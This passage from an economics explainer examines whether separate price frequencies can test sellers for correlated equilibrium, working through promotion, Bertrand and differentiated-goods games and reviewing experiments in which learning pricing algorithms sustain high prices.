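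| 1/3 | 0 to 0.33 | 2 to 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 3 to 4 | 0 to 0.25 | 3.5 to 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 3.6 to 4.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 4.2 to 4.4 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 4 to 4.67 | 0.33 | 4.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 5.4 to 5.6 | none | none |

Half and half leaves the most room. At 90%, the frequencies alone determine each shop's profit to within 0.2 a week.

In larger games an analyst can find the same kind of bounds by using the test's linear program to maximize and minimize profit, instead of to find any solution. Dropping the incentive constraints gives the wider range, which holds whether or not the sellers are in equilibrium. The range is often wide. With two sellers and ten prices each, only 19 of the 20 equalities are independent because each seller's shares add up to 1, so the 100 joint shares can still vary in 81 dimensions.

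Joint records can help a lot even if they cover only some weeks. *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) shows how to combine such partial records with known separate frequencies, without assuming anything about how the records were selected. Suppose the authority finds dated receipts from both shops for some of the 52 weeks. A correlated equilibrium with 26 weeks of H at each shop allows at most 13 weeks at HH. If the receipts show 14 such weeks, the shops were not in a correlated equilibrium, whatever happened in the rest of the year and however the receipts were selected. If they instead show 26 weeks in which exactly one shop was on promotion, there were at most 13 weeks at HH, so the shops' joint frequencies did form a correlated equilibrium.

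### What buyers could find

The separate frequencies also do not determine how often a buyer could find a low price. At least one shop is on promotion in every week except those at HH, so the share of weeks with a promotion is 1 − a. That share is 75% if the shops choose independently, 100% if they take turns and 50% if they always match.

Taking turns therefore gives the shops their highest profit and buyers the most weeks with a promotion, while matching gives the lowest profit and the fewest such weeks. In this game a promotion pays only when the rival isn't running one too. When each shop promotes half the time, profit and buyers' access to a low price depend only on how often the promotions overlap, and both rise as the overlap falls.

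Suppose the regular price is €100 and the promotional price is €80. The average posted price is €90 in all three cases, since it depends only on the separate frequencies. The average of the lower of the two prices is €85 under independent choice, €80 if the shops take turns and €90 if they match. This difference matters to buyers who compare shops but not to those who visit only one, because each shop runs a promotion in half the weeks in every case.

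Profit and access can also move in opposite directions when the frequencies themselves change. If the shops switch from taking turns to Aumann's distribution, with HH, HL and LH at one third each, profit rises from 4 to 4.67 per shop, while the share of weeks with a promotion falls from 100% to 67%.

### When the frequencies do settle joint play

If one of two sellers never changes its price, their separate frequencies determine the joint frequencies. Suppose the first shop charges H all year. The share of HH is then the second shop's frequency of H, and the share of HL is its frequency of L. A pass therefore means that the sellers' actual play was a correlated equilibrium. In the promotion game, these shops pass only if the second is on promotion every week. With more than two sellers, the separate frequencies determine the joint frequencies only if all but one of the sellers keep their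 prices constant.

The frequencies also identify joint play if the game has only one correlated equilibrium, but only for an analyst who already knows that the sellers are in equilibrium. Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026), in *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games*, give matching pennies as an example of such a game. One player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. In the only correlated equilibrium, each player independently chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Two players who always showed the same side, heads half the time, would have the same separate frequencies and would pass the test, although one of them would lose every round.

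### Who would have only separate frequencies

All of this matters only if the analyst can't match the sellers' records. Chambers and colleagues say that anyone who knows the joint frequencies can test for correlated equilibrium directly. That test is stricter, because it would catch the shops that always match each other's prices. One objection is that pricing programs keep timestamped logs, so an authority with both sellers' logs can line them up.

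The paper's example of confidential bids in procurement is weaker than it appears. All the bids for a contract respond to the same tender, so anyone who has each firm's complete bids, labelled by tender, also has the joint history. In Britain, the problem is instead that the government publishes data on contract awards but doesn't centrally collect losing bids, according to *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a policy paper from the CMA, the national competition authority. Where suppliers work for several public bodies, officials at each body see only part of those suppliers' bidding. An analyst with only the winning bids lacks the separate frequencies as well as the joint history, since a firm's winning bids are a biased sample of all its bids.

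The CMA describes fuller records in Spain, Portugal and Korea, which have databases of bids, including unsuccessful ones, that competition authorities can use. Korea's system draws on 16 procurement platforms and 1,042 awarding bodies. The CMA wants Britain to retain bids in the same way, with commercially sensitive information kept secure but open to the relevant authorities. The public would not see the joint history, but the authority could still match every bid.

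According to research cited by the OECD, detailed and early disclosure of bids and bidders' identities can help firms monitor one another and sustain a cartel. The OECD (2025) guidelines on bid rigging therefore advise officials to avoid public bid openings where possible, so an academic or a journalist may have much less data than the authority does.

But even outsiders don't always get separate frequencies. American rules for organised electricity markets, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), normally require market operators to release bids within three months and to mask the bidders' identities, though each operator's market monitor has complete access to the underlying databases. If the two shops' weekly prices were published in masked form, with no code to follow a shop from one week to the next, an outsider would see how often both charged H, which is a, the number that the separate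 frequencies leave out, but not how often each shop did. If exactly one shop was on promotion every week, for instance, the outsider couldn't tell whether the shops took turns or the same one ran every promotion.

For some retail prices, anyone can do the matching. German petrol stations have had to report changes in the price of the main fuels "in real time" since August 2013, according to *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, a page from the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's cartel office. The office passes the data on to consumer information services. Britain's *Fuel Finder* service requires updates within 30 minutes of any change and makes the data openly available, so an analyst could match the prices of two neighbouring British stations in time to within about half an hour.

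Even when both logs record times, the analyst must still decide what counts as the same period. Brown and MacKay find that online retailers change prices at regular intervals that differ from firm to firm. Suppose the first coffee-machine shop switches between H and L every Monday, and the second copies its price every Thursday. Their prices differ from Monday to Wednesday and match from Thursday to Sunday. An analyst who records prices only on Tuesdays will conclude that the shops take turns, while one who records them only on Fridays will conclude that they always match. Counting every day gives HH a share of 2/7, slightly more than a correlated equilibrium allows. Under all three methods, each shop charges H half the time, so the shops pass the test on separate frequencies in every case.

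The second shop in this example also knows the first shop's price when it sets its own, but the theorem applies to games in which everyone moves simultaneously. Matching the logs more finely doesn't fix that, because the analyst would need a different stage game, in which the second shop chooses a rule for responding to the first shop's price.

The data assumption fits best when nobody recorded the players' actions together, as in the other example that Chambers and colleagues give. An analyst studies how communication before an election affects turnout, using surveys that ask people one at a time how likely they are to vote. The surveys don't show whether friends tend to vote together, and there are no dated logs that could be matched afterwards to find out.

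For pricing programs, the assumption is most plausible where the law prevents the shops' logs from being combined. The OECD reports that legal constraints and confidentiality rules often hinder information sharing between enforcement authorities. If two agencies each held one shop's dated log and could exchange only yearly totals, they would have exactly the data the theorem requires.

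## Which prices correlated equilibrium allows

In the promotion game, both shops could hold the regular price in anywhere from a third to two thirds of the weeks and still pass the test. The range is this wide because the game's payoffs are unusual. In the pricing games that economists use most, the set of correlated equilibria is much smaller and often contains only the Nash equilibrium.

### Identical goods

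The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the oldest of these games in 1883. Sellers offer the same product and have the same unit cost. All buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers that tie split them equally. If two sellers both charged more than cost, either could win the whole market by charging a cent less than the other. So in the only Nash equilibrium, both charge their cost and make no profit.

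Jann and Schottmüller (2015), in *Correlated equilibria in homogeneous good Bertrand competition*, prove that undercutting is still profitable even when a seller knows only its own suggested price, as in a correlated equilibrium. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore the Nash equilibrium.

Their argument looks at the highest prices in use. Suppose costs are zero, and €100 is the highest price at which anyone ever buys. We can treat the two sellers as interchangeable, because averaging a correlated equilibrium with its mirror image gives another one with the same total profit. Now let one seller charge €75 whenever the mediator suggests something between €75 and €100. If the rival is below €75, the seller makes no sale either way. If the rival is also between €75 and €100, the seller was equally likely to have been the cheaper or the dearer of the two. Where it was cheaper, it gives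 up at most €25 a unit. Where it was dearer, it now sells at €75 what it would not have sold at all. The change pays on average, so the supposed equilibrium isn't one. The same reasoning rules out every top price above cost. (Ties need a separate step, but a seller that expects to tie can gain by shaving its price slightly.)

The proof requires a limit on what a monopolist could earn. Jann and Schottmüller point out that without this limit, even sellers who choose independently can make large profits in equilibrium. They also extend the result to any number of sellers with different costs, where the price buyers pay never exceeds the second-lowest cost.

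Real prices move in steps, and the frequency test needs a finite list of them. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, work out the discrete case. Their prices are 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. With unit cost c below 1 and total demand f(p) at price p, each of two sellers earns at most

f(c + 1/k)/k

in any correlated equilibrium. They trace the study of correlated equilibrium under linear market demand back to 2008, but their own bound holds for any demand that doesn't rise with price.

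Suppose prices are whole euros up to €100, each seller's cost is €60, and 100 customers a week buy from the cheaper seller whatever the price. If €63 were the highest price in use, a seller told to charge it could sell only when the other charged it too, and would then earn €3 on half the customers. It would do better to charge €62 and earn €2 on all of them. The same comparison rules out every higher price. It does not rule out €62, because €2 on half the customers equals €1 on all of them. One seller cannot charge €61 while the other charges €62, because the seller at €62 would do better to match the lower price. In every correlated equilibrium, then, both sellers charge the same price, which is €60, €61 or €62. Each earns at most €100 a week, while a monopolist would earn €4,000. If demand is even slightly higher at €61 than at €62, the price of €62 is also ruled out.

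The frequency test is therefore very strict here. It fails any seller that ever charges €63 or more, including a program that occasionally experiments with a high price. The amount of regret is more informative than whether a seller passes. If both sellers always charge €80, each could earn €900 more a week by charging €79, so their total swap regret is €1,800 a week. If each charges €61 in 99% of weeks and €80 in the other 1%, the smallest total regret consistent with those frequencies is less than €1 a week.

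Assuming only that sellers are rational, and expect each other to be, gives the same answer as the equilibrium conditions in some versions of the game but not in others. Economists call a price *rationalizable* if it is a best choice given some belief about the rivals, who in turn make best choices given some belief, and so on. Jann and Schottmüller note that every price is rationalizable in their version, because a seller whose rival charges exactly its cost earns nothing at any price. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, get a different answer on a grid whose lowest price is slightly above cost, so that a seller can always earn something by charging it. If market demand falls in a straight line and the price steps are small enough, undercutting rules out the highest price, then the next highest, until only the lowest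 remains. Their definition of rationalizable allows a seller to believe that its rivals' prices are correlated, and they prove that every price used in a correlated equilibrium is rationalizable under this definition.

### Differentiated goods

Most sellers would not lose every customer by charging a cent more than a rival. In one of the markets that Bichler and colleagues simulate, scaled up here to euros, a seller with no costs attracts

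48 − 0.9 · (own price) + 0.6 · (rival's price)

customers. If it expects its rival to charge q on average, its best price is 26.67 + q/3. Only the average matters, because profit is linear in the rival's price. The Nash price is €40, where each seller earns €1,440. At €80 each, the prices that maximize joint profit, each would earn €1,920.

Suppose the sellers can charge anything from €0 to €100. Whatever a seller expects its rival to charge, its best price lies between €26.67 and €60. Each seller can work out that its rival will price in this range, so its own best price must lie between €35.56 and €46.67, and after another round between €38.52 and €42.22. Each round reduces the distance from €40 to each end of the range by two thirds, so the range shrinks to €40. A mediator's private suggestion can change what a seller expects its rival to charge, but only within this shrinking range, so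 the only correlated equilibrium is for both to charge €40.

This is a special case of a theorem by Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*. The theorem covers *supermodular* games, in which a player gains more from raising its own action when others raise theirs. For sellers, a price increase becomes more attractive when rivals charge more. Suppose we repeatedly delete every price that some other price beats whatever the rivals charge. Each seller is left with a highest and a lowest surviving price. It is a Nash equilibrium for all sellers to charge their highest surviving prices, and another for all to charge their lowest. The prices in every correlated equilibrium lie between those in these two equilibria, so if the two coincide, there is no other correlated equilibrium.

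The theorem covers more demand models than the definition might suggest, because deleting dominated prices requires only knowing which of two prices earns more against given rival prices, and taking logarithms of profits doesn't change that. Milgrom and Roberts show that the logarithms of profits satisfy the condition whenever a firm's demand becomes less elastic as its competitors raise their prices. Their examples include linear demand, logit demand (in which each buyer picks one product or none, with probabilities that depend on prices), demand with a constant elasticity of substitution, and translog demand. They state that the equilibrium is unique for the first three. For translog demand, the upper and lower bounds apply, but they don't claim that the bounds coincide.

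Identical goods don't satisfy the condition. A seller that raises its price from €65 to €75 loses all its customers if its rival charges €70, but has none to lose if its rival charges €60, so the increase is less attractive when the rival is more expensive. The promotion game fails for a similar reason, since a seller that switches from L to H gains 1 if its rival is at L and loses 1 if its rival is at H. With two players, reversing the order of one player's actions makes the promotion game supermodular, an approach Milgrom and Roberts mention for games in which firms choose quantities. But the highest and lowest equilibria are then HL and LH, the two extremes of the reordered game, so the theorem does not rule anything out.

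### What a coarse price grid changes

Uniqueness can also fail when the allowed prices are widely spaced. For linear demand and identical sellers, Bichler and colleagues prove that only the two grid prices on either side of the continuous Nash price can be rationalizable. For logit demand, the rationalizable prices lie between the lowest and highest Nash prices of the discrete game.

Suppose the two sellers in the linear example can charge only €10, €30, €50, €70 or €90. A seller's best choice is the available price closest to 26.67 + q/3. That is €30 if the rival charges €30 and €50 if the rival charges €50. The other three prices are never best, whatever the rival charges. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both sellers to charge €30, with a profit of €1,170 each, and another for both to charge €50, with a profit of €1,650 each.

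A seller told to charge €50 will obey if its rival charges €50 at least half the time, and the same holds for €30. Any mixture of the two matching outcomes is therefore a correlated equilibrium, so the test passes any two sellers that charge €50 equally often. It would even pass two sellers that each charge €50 half the time but never in the same week, although each would gain by matching the other. If prices could move in one-euro steps, correlated equilibrium would allow only €40 in this example.

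### What the test asks when the equilibrium is unique

When the only correlated equilibrium has each seller charging one fixed price, the theorem on separate frequencies adds little, because the linear program reduces to checking whether every seller charged its Nash price in every week. If they all did, dated logs would not change the verdict, since no seller's price varied.

A failure then means only that at least one seller departed from the Nash price, in either direction. In the linear example with fine price steps, two sellers who both charge €80 fail the test, each with a swap regret of €640. Two sellers who both charge €30 also fail, though their customers are better off than in equilibrium. No record can pass the correlated equilibrium test but fail the Nash test, a pattern that Chambers and colleagues suggested might point to collusion. In these standard models, the analyst's main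 task is to work out the Nash price, which depends on costs and demand.

### Capacity limits, loyal customers and unequal costs

Real sellers earn more than Bertrand's model predicts. Maiti and colleagues list several features economists have used to explain this, including limited capacity, buyers who search and poorly informed buyers. None of the uniqueness results above covers markets with such features. A small example shows what can happen in these markets.

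Six customers want one unit each. Two are loyal to the first seller, two are loyal to the second, and two buy from whichever is cheaper. The cheaper seller then sells four units and the dearer one two, or each sells three if they tie. Capacity limits can produce the same numbers. If nobody is loyal but each seller can serve only four customers, the dearer seller gets the two who are left over. With no costs and three possible prices, a seller's profit is:

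| Own price | Rival at €99 | Rival at €77 | Rival at €63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **€99** | 297 | 198 | 198 |
| **€77** | 308 | 231 | 154 |
| **€63** | 252 | 252 | 189 |

The best reply to €99 is €77, and the best reply to €77 is €63. But the best reply to €63 is to give up on the contested customers and go back to €99, so no pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium. If each seller independently picks each price a third of the time, every price earns 231 on average, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

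It is also the only correlated equilibrium. Combining the incentive constraints for a seller told to charge €99 shows that its rival must be at €63 at least as often as at €77. A seller told €77 must face €99 at least as often as €63, and one told €63 must face €77 at least as often as €99. Writing q(99, 63) for the frequency with which the first seller charges €99 and the second €63, and applying these three conditions to the two sellers in turn, gives

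q(99, 63) ≥ q(99, 77) ≥ q(63, 77) ≥ q(63, 99) ≥ q(77, 99) ≥ q(77, 63) ≥ q(99, 63)

The chain ends where it began, so all six frequencies are equal. The constraints then force the three matching outcomes to have that frequency too.

As in matching pennies, sellers can pass the test without playing the only correlated equilibrium. Sellers that always charge the same price as each other, using each price a third of the time, earn 239 on average, more than in the equilibrium. If the market has loyal customers, the two customers who compare prices pay about €80 on average instead of €72.

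No choice of two prices would make this example reproduce the promotion game. In that game, a seller earns more by promoting alone than when both hold the regular price. Here, four sales at the low price would have to earn more than three at the high price, so the low price would have to be more than three quarters of the high one. A seller must also earn more by holding the regular price against a promotion than when both promote, but that requires the low price to be less than two thirds of the high one, so the two conditions can't both be met. To get the promotion game's pattern, promotions would have to bring in new buyers, and more of them when only one seller promotes. For example, the regular price could be €100 and the promotional price €60, with enough capacity to serve any extra customers. If a single promotion attracted two extra customers and simultaneous promotions attracted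 none, each seller would earn €300 when both hold the regular price and €180 when both promote. A lone promoter would earn €360 and its rival €200, which is the same ranking as in the promotion game.

Unequal costs also create many equilibria, but at low prices. Suppose two sellers of an identical good have costs of €20 and €50, and prices are whole euros. If the low-cost seller charges €30 and the high-cost seller charges €31, neither gains by changing its price. The low-cost seller would have to share its customers at €31 and would lose them all above that, while the high-cost seller would sell at a loss if it matched or undercut €30. The same is true at other prices between the two costs, although textbooks usually put the equilibrium price at or just below €50. Maiti and colleagues prove that the high-cost seller earns nothing in any correlated equilibrium if the costs differ by more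 than one price step.

They also ran learning programs designed to eliminate swap regret, for ten million rounds each, with the first seller's cost set to zero. With prices scaled so that the highest is €100, the most common selling price was close to €50 when the second seller's cost was €50. When the second seller's cost was €100, the most common price was about €80, and it moved to roughly €70 or €90 when one program learned faster than the other. If the sellers' costs differ by at least two price steps and some buyers would pay more than the higher cost, a pass on the frequency test means that the low-cost seller never charged more than its rival's cost, but it doesn't determine which price below that level to expect.

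### High prices in coarse correlated equilibrium

Coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no seller can gain by committing to one fixed price, and in Bertrand's game this allows much higher prices. According to Maiti and colleagues, Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010 that identical sellers facing linear market demand can earn high profits in such an equilibrium. Maiti and colleagues extend the result to any market demand that doesn't rise with price.

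In their construction the two sellers always charge the same price, which varies at random. Take the simplest case, with no costs and a fixed number of buyers who will pay up to €100. Draw the common price so that the chance of its being at least x is B/x, for every x from B to €100. The average price is then

B · (1 + ln(100/B))

and each seller earns half of that per buyer. A seller that instead committed to a price x would win the market only when the draw was higher, so it would earn at most x · B/x = B. Committing doesn't pay as long as half the average price is at least B. This holds when ln(100/B) is at least 1, so the largest possible B is 100/e, or about €36.79.

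At that value the price averages €73.58 and is exactly €100 in 37% of periods. Each seller earns 1/e, or about 37%, of the monopoly profit, so together they earn about 74%. But a seller told to charge €100 knows that its rival is charging €100 too. By charging €99 it would earn €99 per buyer instead of €50. Slightly undercutting every suggestion would almost double its profit, so its swap regret is nearly as large as its profit.

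For general demand, Maiti and colleagues replace x in the formula B/x with the highest monopoly profit at any price up to x. This guarantees each seller at least 1/(4e²) of the monopoly profit, or about 3.4%. The actual maximum seems much higher. When they computed it for constant, linear, quadratic and exponential demand, it approached 1/e in each case as the price steps became finer.

An analyst could use the coarse constraints in the frequency test's linear program instead of the ordinary ones. Sellers following this scheme would pass the coarse version of the test but fail the ordinary one, so high prices for identical goods can pass only with the coarse constraints.

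The total profit sellers can earn falls quickly as their number grows. Each gets a smaller share when all charge the same price, but a seller that commits to a lower price can still win every customer. In the simple example, the same calculation shows that the largest total profit for n sellers is n/eⁿ⁻¹ times the monopoly profit, which is 74% for two sellers, 41% for three, 20% for four, 9% for five and 4% for six. Maiti and colleagues prove that total profit also falls exponentially for general demand, apart from a small term that depends on the price step. In their computations, total profit became negligible beyond five sellers.

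High prices are still possible when only one of two sellers avoids swap regret. In an example by Maiti and colleagues with constant demand, the first seller has no swap regret and the second has no external regret. The first draws its price from a distribution like the one above. The second charges one step more than the first with probability 1/2, and otherwise charges half the first seller's price.

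When the first seller is told to charge x, it makes a sale half the time, so it earns x/2 on average. To make the sale every time, it would have to charge less than x/2, which would earn it no more. The second seller makes sales only when it halves the price, but it still earns at least as much as it could with any fixed price. Maiti and colleagues guarantee only a minute profit in their proof, about 0.01% of the monopoly profit for the first seller. With very fine price steps and a better choice of the lowest price, the same scheme gives the first seller about 10% of the monopoly profit and the second about 5%. They also show that in a market with three or more sellers, the selling price stays within two steps of cost if at least two sellers have no swap regret.

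These results show which outcomes are possible, and Maiti and colleagues stress that a program without external regret need not end up at high prices. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, study programs that repeatedly shift probability in the direction that raises expected profit fastest. They show that, in the long run, such programs satisfy constraints beyond the coarse condition. If at least two sellers share the lowest cost and profit is a strictly concave function of price, only the Nash equilibria of Bertrand's game satisfy these constraints.

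The gap between the two concepts also depends on how buyers respond to prices. Bichler and colleagues computed coarse correlated equilibria for two sellers with nine possible prices each. They found equilibria with prices far above the Nash price when the goods were identical, but only prices near it under the linear differentiated demand used earlier.

A short calculation explains the second result. Let a and b be the differences between the two sellers' prices and the Nash price of €40. If each seller on its own switched to €40, their gains would add up to

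0.9 · (a² + b²) − 1.2 · a · b

which is at least 0.3 · (a² + b²). The total is positive unless both sellers are already at €40, so in any other joint distribution at least one of them would gain by committing to that price. In this market, even the coarse condition leaves only the Nash price.

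## How learning agents reach high prices, and how each case would test

In most standard pricing games, correlated equilibrium allows little besides the Nash price. But in simulations of these games, learning programs often settle on much higher prices. Some have learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, while others have never learned that undercutting would raise their profit. Even a program that learns well can end up with a high price if its rival draws prices at random.

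### Learned punishment

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two identical sellers face logit demand and have a unit cost of 1. The Nash price is about 1.47, and joint profit is highest at about 1.92. Each seller's program chooses among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97.

The programs use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and price a. Here the state is the pair of prices charged in the previous period, so the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total profit, with later profits discounted, from charging a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each period the program revises the one entry it has just used:

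new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · max over b of Q(s′, b)]

The new state is s′, the learning rate α is the weight on new information, and δ (0.95 here) is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. Most of the time the program charges the price with the highest entry. It also tries random prices, often at first and then less and less. It receives no information about demand, and the only information it receives about its rival is the rival's last price.

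Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning parameters, and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. At a mid-range setting, this took 850,000 periods on average. They measured the *profit gain*, which is 0% if the sellers earn the Nash profit and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist would. The profit gain averaged between 70% and 90% across the settings. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

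To find out what kept prices up, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to 1.54, however deep the forced cut had been. The forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not punish a price cut, earned little more than the Nash profit.

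Almost all of these sessions would fail the frequency test. On this price grid, both sellers charging 1.47 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both charging 1.51. With logit demand, no correlated equilibrium uses a price above the highest Nash price, so any seller that ever charges more than 1.51 fails the test. If both always charge 1.78, each earns 32.2 a period (with profits multiplied by 100), but would earn 35.4 by charging 1.62 while its rival stayed at 1.78. Each therefore has a swap regret of about 3, or nearly 10% of its profit.

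The forced price cuts lost money despite this regret because the rival responded to them, whereas swap regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed. In 64% of the sessions in that setting, both programs ended up charging a constant price. In most of the others, prices repeated every two periods.

Those programs set their prices simultaneously. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein 2020), the sellers take turns, and each sees only its rival's current price. They offer an identical good and have no costs. Rescaled to euros, prices run from €0 to €60 in steps of €10, and 60 − p customers buy when the lower price is p. After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game with profits above the competitive level. In 241 of those, both sellers charged €30, the price that maximizes joint profit. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price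 in these 241 runs, that seller lost more in the ensuing price war than it had gained from the cut. The price then jumped back to €30.

If we treat each period as a one-shot pricing game, only prices of €0 and €10 pass the frequency test. Two sellers at €30 earn €450 each, but either could earn €800 by charging €20, so they fail the test with a swap regret of €350 each.

But Klein's competitive benchmark would fail the test too. When sellers take turns, always charging one step above cost is no longer the natural benchmark, because a patient seller can do better by raising its price and letting its rival undercut it. Klein instead uses a cycle in which the sellers undercut each other from €40 down to €0 and then start again. Each seller earns an average of €220 a period, less than the €250 it would earn if both always charged €10. The cycle fails only because the theorem assumes sellers move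 simultaneously.

When Klein divided the price range into 24 intervals instead of six, the programs hardly ever reached an equilibrium. They mostly ended up in similar price cycles, but with higher average profits. The same program always bore the cost of raising its price, and the other benefited.

### Genuine and accidental collusion

Economists disagree about whether such programs collude or just fail to compete. The most detailed criticism comes from den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*. They study the same algorithm in a market with only two prices, where they can identify every pair of strategies that amounts to a reward-punishment scheme. They find that the programs often fail to reach such a pair, and that many of the high prices come from other strategies. They also show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut.

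A simple case shows why the pattern alone is not enough. Suppose the sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues can charge only the Nash price or the monopoly price. With profits again multiplied by 100, the stage game is:

| | Second seller: high price | Second seller: low price |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller: high price** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **First seller: low price** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

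Suppose each program charges the high price if both charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price once, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. The cut raises the seller's profit by about 3 in the first period and lowers it by about 11 in the next. This loss deters the cut unless the seller values next period's profit at less than about a quarter of this period's. The prices after a forced cut are the same whether or not the loss deters the seller.

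Calvano and colleagues did check whether price cuts were profitable, and this is the best evidence for their case. After a small forced cut, both programs went on to charge even less, which is hard to explain as a mere drift back to old prices. But both programs were playing a best response to each other in only about half of the sessions, although the rest came close. The average profit gain was 85.4% in the sessions that reached an equilibrium and 84.9% in all sessions, so reaching an exact equilibrium made almost no difference to profit.

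Another objection is that no firm would want to use these programs. In the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, the critics argue that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the first alternative pricing rule they tried did better. The sellers must also start the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and possible prices, and the critics say this much coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

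Later experiments support part of this objection. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) paired programs that had trained with different partners. Collusion broke down and prices became competitive, because each program had learned to deal with one particular rival. A program might therefore fail the frequency test with its old partner and pass with a new one, without changing its strategy.

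The result can also depend on the prices at which the sellers start. In a version of the market with three prices (the Nash price, the monopoly price and one halfway between), Eschenbaum and Meylahn list 101 Nash equilibria of the repeated game that arise at different discount factors. From most starting points, 28 of them lead to the Nash price, 48 to the middle price and 25 to the monopoly price. In the stage game's only correlated equilibrium, both sellers charge the Nash price, so the long-run frequencies pass the test in the first 28 cases and fail in the other 73. But 27 of those 28 equilibria include a threat to charge the Nash price forever after any deviation. If the sellers start at the high price that this threat sustains, they stay there and fail the test.

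### Repricing at different times

The programs do not have to reprice at the same moment. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, each of two sellers reprices at random times, and whenever one does, the other reprices at the same moment with probability q. At q = 1 they always reprice together, and at q = 0 their timing is independent.

The effect depends on what information the programs have. When each had its rival's current price, profits stayed high even at q = 0, and the programs still punished price cuts. When each had only the rival's average price since its own last update, there was hardly any sign of punishment at low values of q, and profits were barely higher than with random pricing. These results come from only ten runs for each value of q, compared with 1,000 sessions per setting in the 2020 experiment. Both sellers also still used the same algorithm and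 settings.

Many real sellers can see their rivals' current prices. Klein cites a 2017 European Commission survey in which most online retailers said they tracked competitors' prices, and two thirds of those automatically adjusted their own prices in response.

### High prices without threats

A program that doesn't condition on past prices can't punish a rival, but it may still charge high prices. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, described by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning programs that chose firms' quantities restricted output even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits.

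*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* explains one way this can happen, which it credits to Banchio and Mantegazza. Banchio and Skrzypacz, among others, had seen the same behaviour in other settings. Suppose each program in the two-price game above keeps just one estimate for each price. While both charge the high price, each earns 33.7. Then one tries the low price, earns 36.8 and switches to it, and the other soon does the same. Both now earn 22.3, so their estimates for the low price fall. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because each program revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged. Eventually the estimate for the low price falls below the estimate for the high one. If both programs switch back at about the same time, each earns 33.7 again and a new phase of high prices begins.

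This requires the two programs to return to the high price together. A program that returns alone earns only 11.8 and soon lowers its price again. After two such programs had run for 100,000 simultaneous updates, making their timing independent ended the phases of high prices, and both programs mostly charged the low price. With 20 possible prices, profits at q = 0 were close to the competitive level.

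In the two-price game the high price is strictly dominated, so a seller that ever charges it fails the frequency test. The programs would fail even after their timing became independent. They still chose at random in 20% of their updates, and half of those choices were the high price, so each would charge it at least 10% of the time. In the stage game above, this alone would produce a swap regret of at least 0.3 per period, compared with at least 3 for a seller that always charged the high price. The size of the regret therefore distinguishes occasional experiments from persistently high prices better than a pass or fail result does.

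Abada and Lambin argue that programs can also get stuck at high prices because they experiment too little. According to Bichler and colleagues, later work by Abada and others found no collusion when Q-learning programs experimented enough. Similarly, den Boer and colleagues report that in simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, prices became competitive when each program also worked out what its other prices would have earned and updated all its estimates at once.

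Programs may also experiment a lot, but in step with each other. Hansen, Misra and Pai studied Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a method that picks the price with the highest plausible profit given the results so far. If two sellers run identical copies and demand is not too noisy, the copies tend to try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other.

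Bichler and colleagues tested UCB and several other methods in markets with all-or-nothing, linear and logit demand. UCB led to high prices when every seller used it, while the other methods they focused on converged to the Nash equilibrium. When sellers used different methods, including UCB, prices quickly fell to the Nash level. High prices were much less common with more than three sellers.

Programs that punish price cuts and programs that experiment with the same prices at the same time can leave exactly the same records. In the two-price game, suppose one pair of sellers follows the rule described earlier, under which any price cut leads to a period of low prices. Another pair runs identical programs that both tried the high price and earned 33.7, then both tried the low price and earned 22.3, so they settled on the high price. Neither program has tried the low price while the other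 charged the high price, which would earn it 36.8.

From then on, both pairs charge the high price every period. Both fail the frequency test, with the same smallest total regret of about 6 a period. Matching the records by date wouldn't distinguish them, because their joint frequencies are also the same. The pairs would behave differently only if a seller cut its price. In the first pair, the rival would respond in the next period. In the second, the rival would have no rule for responding, and the seller that cut its price would learn that undercutting is profitable.

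### A good learner facing random prices

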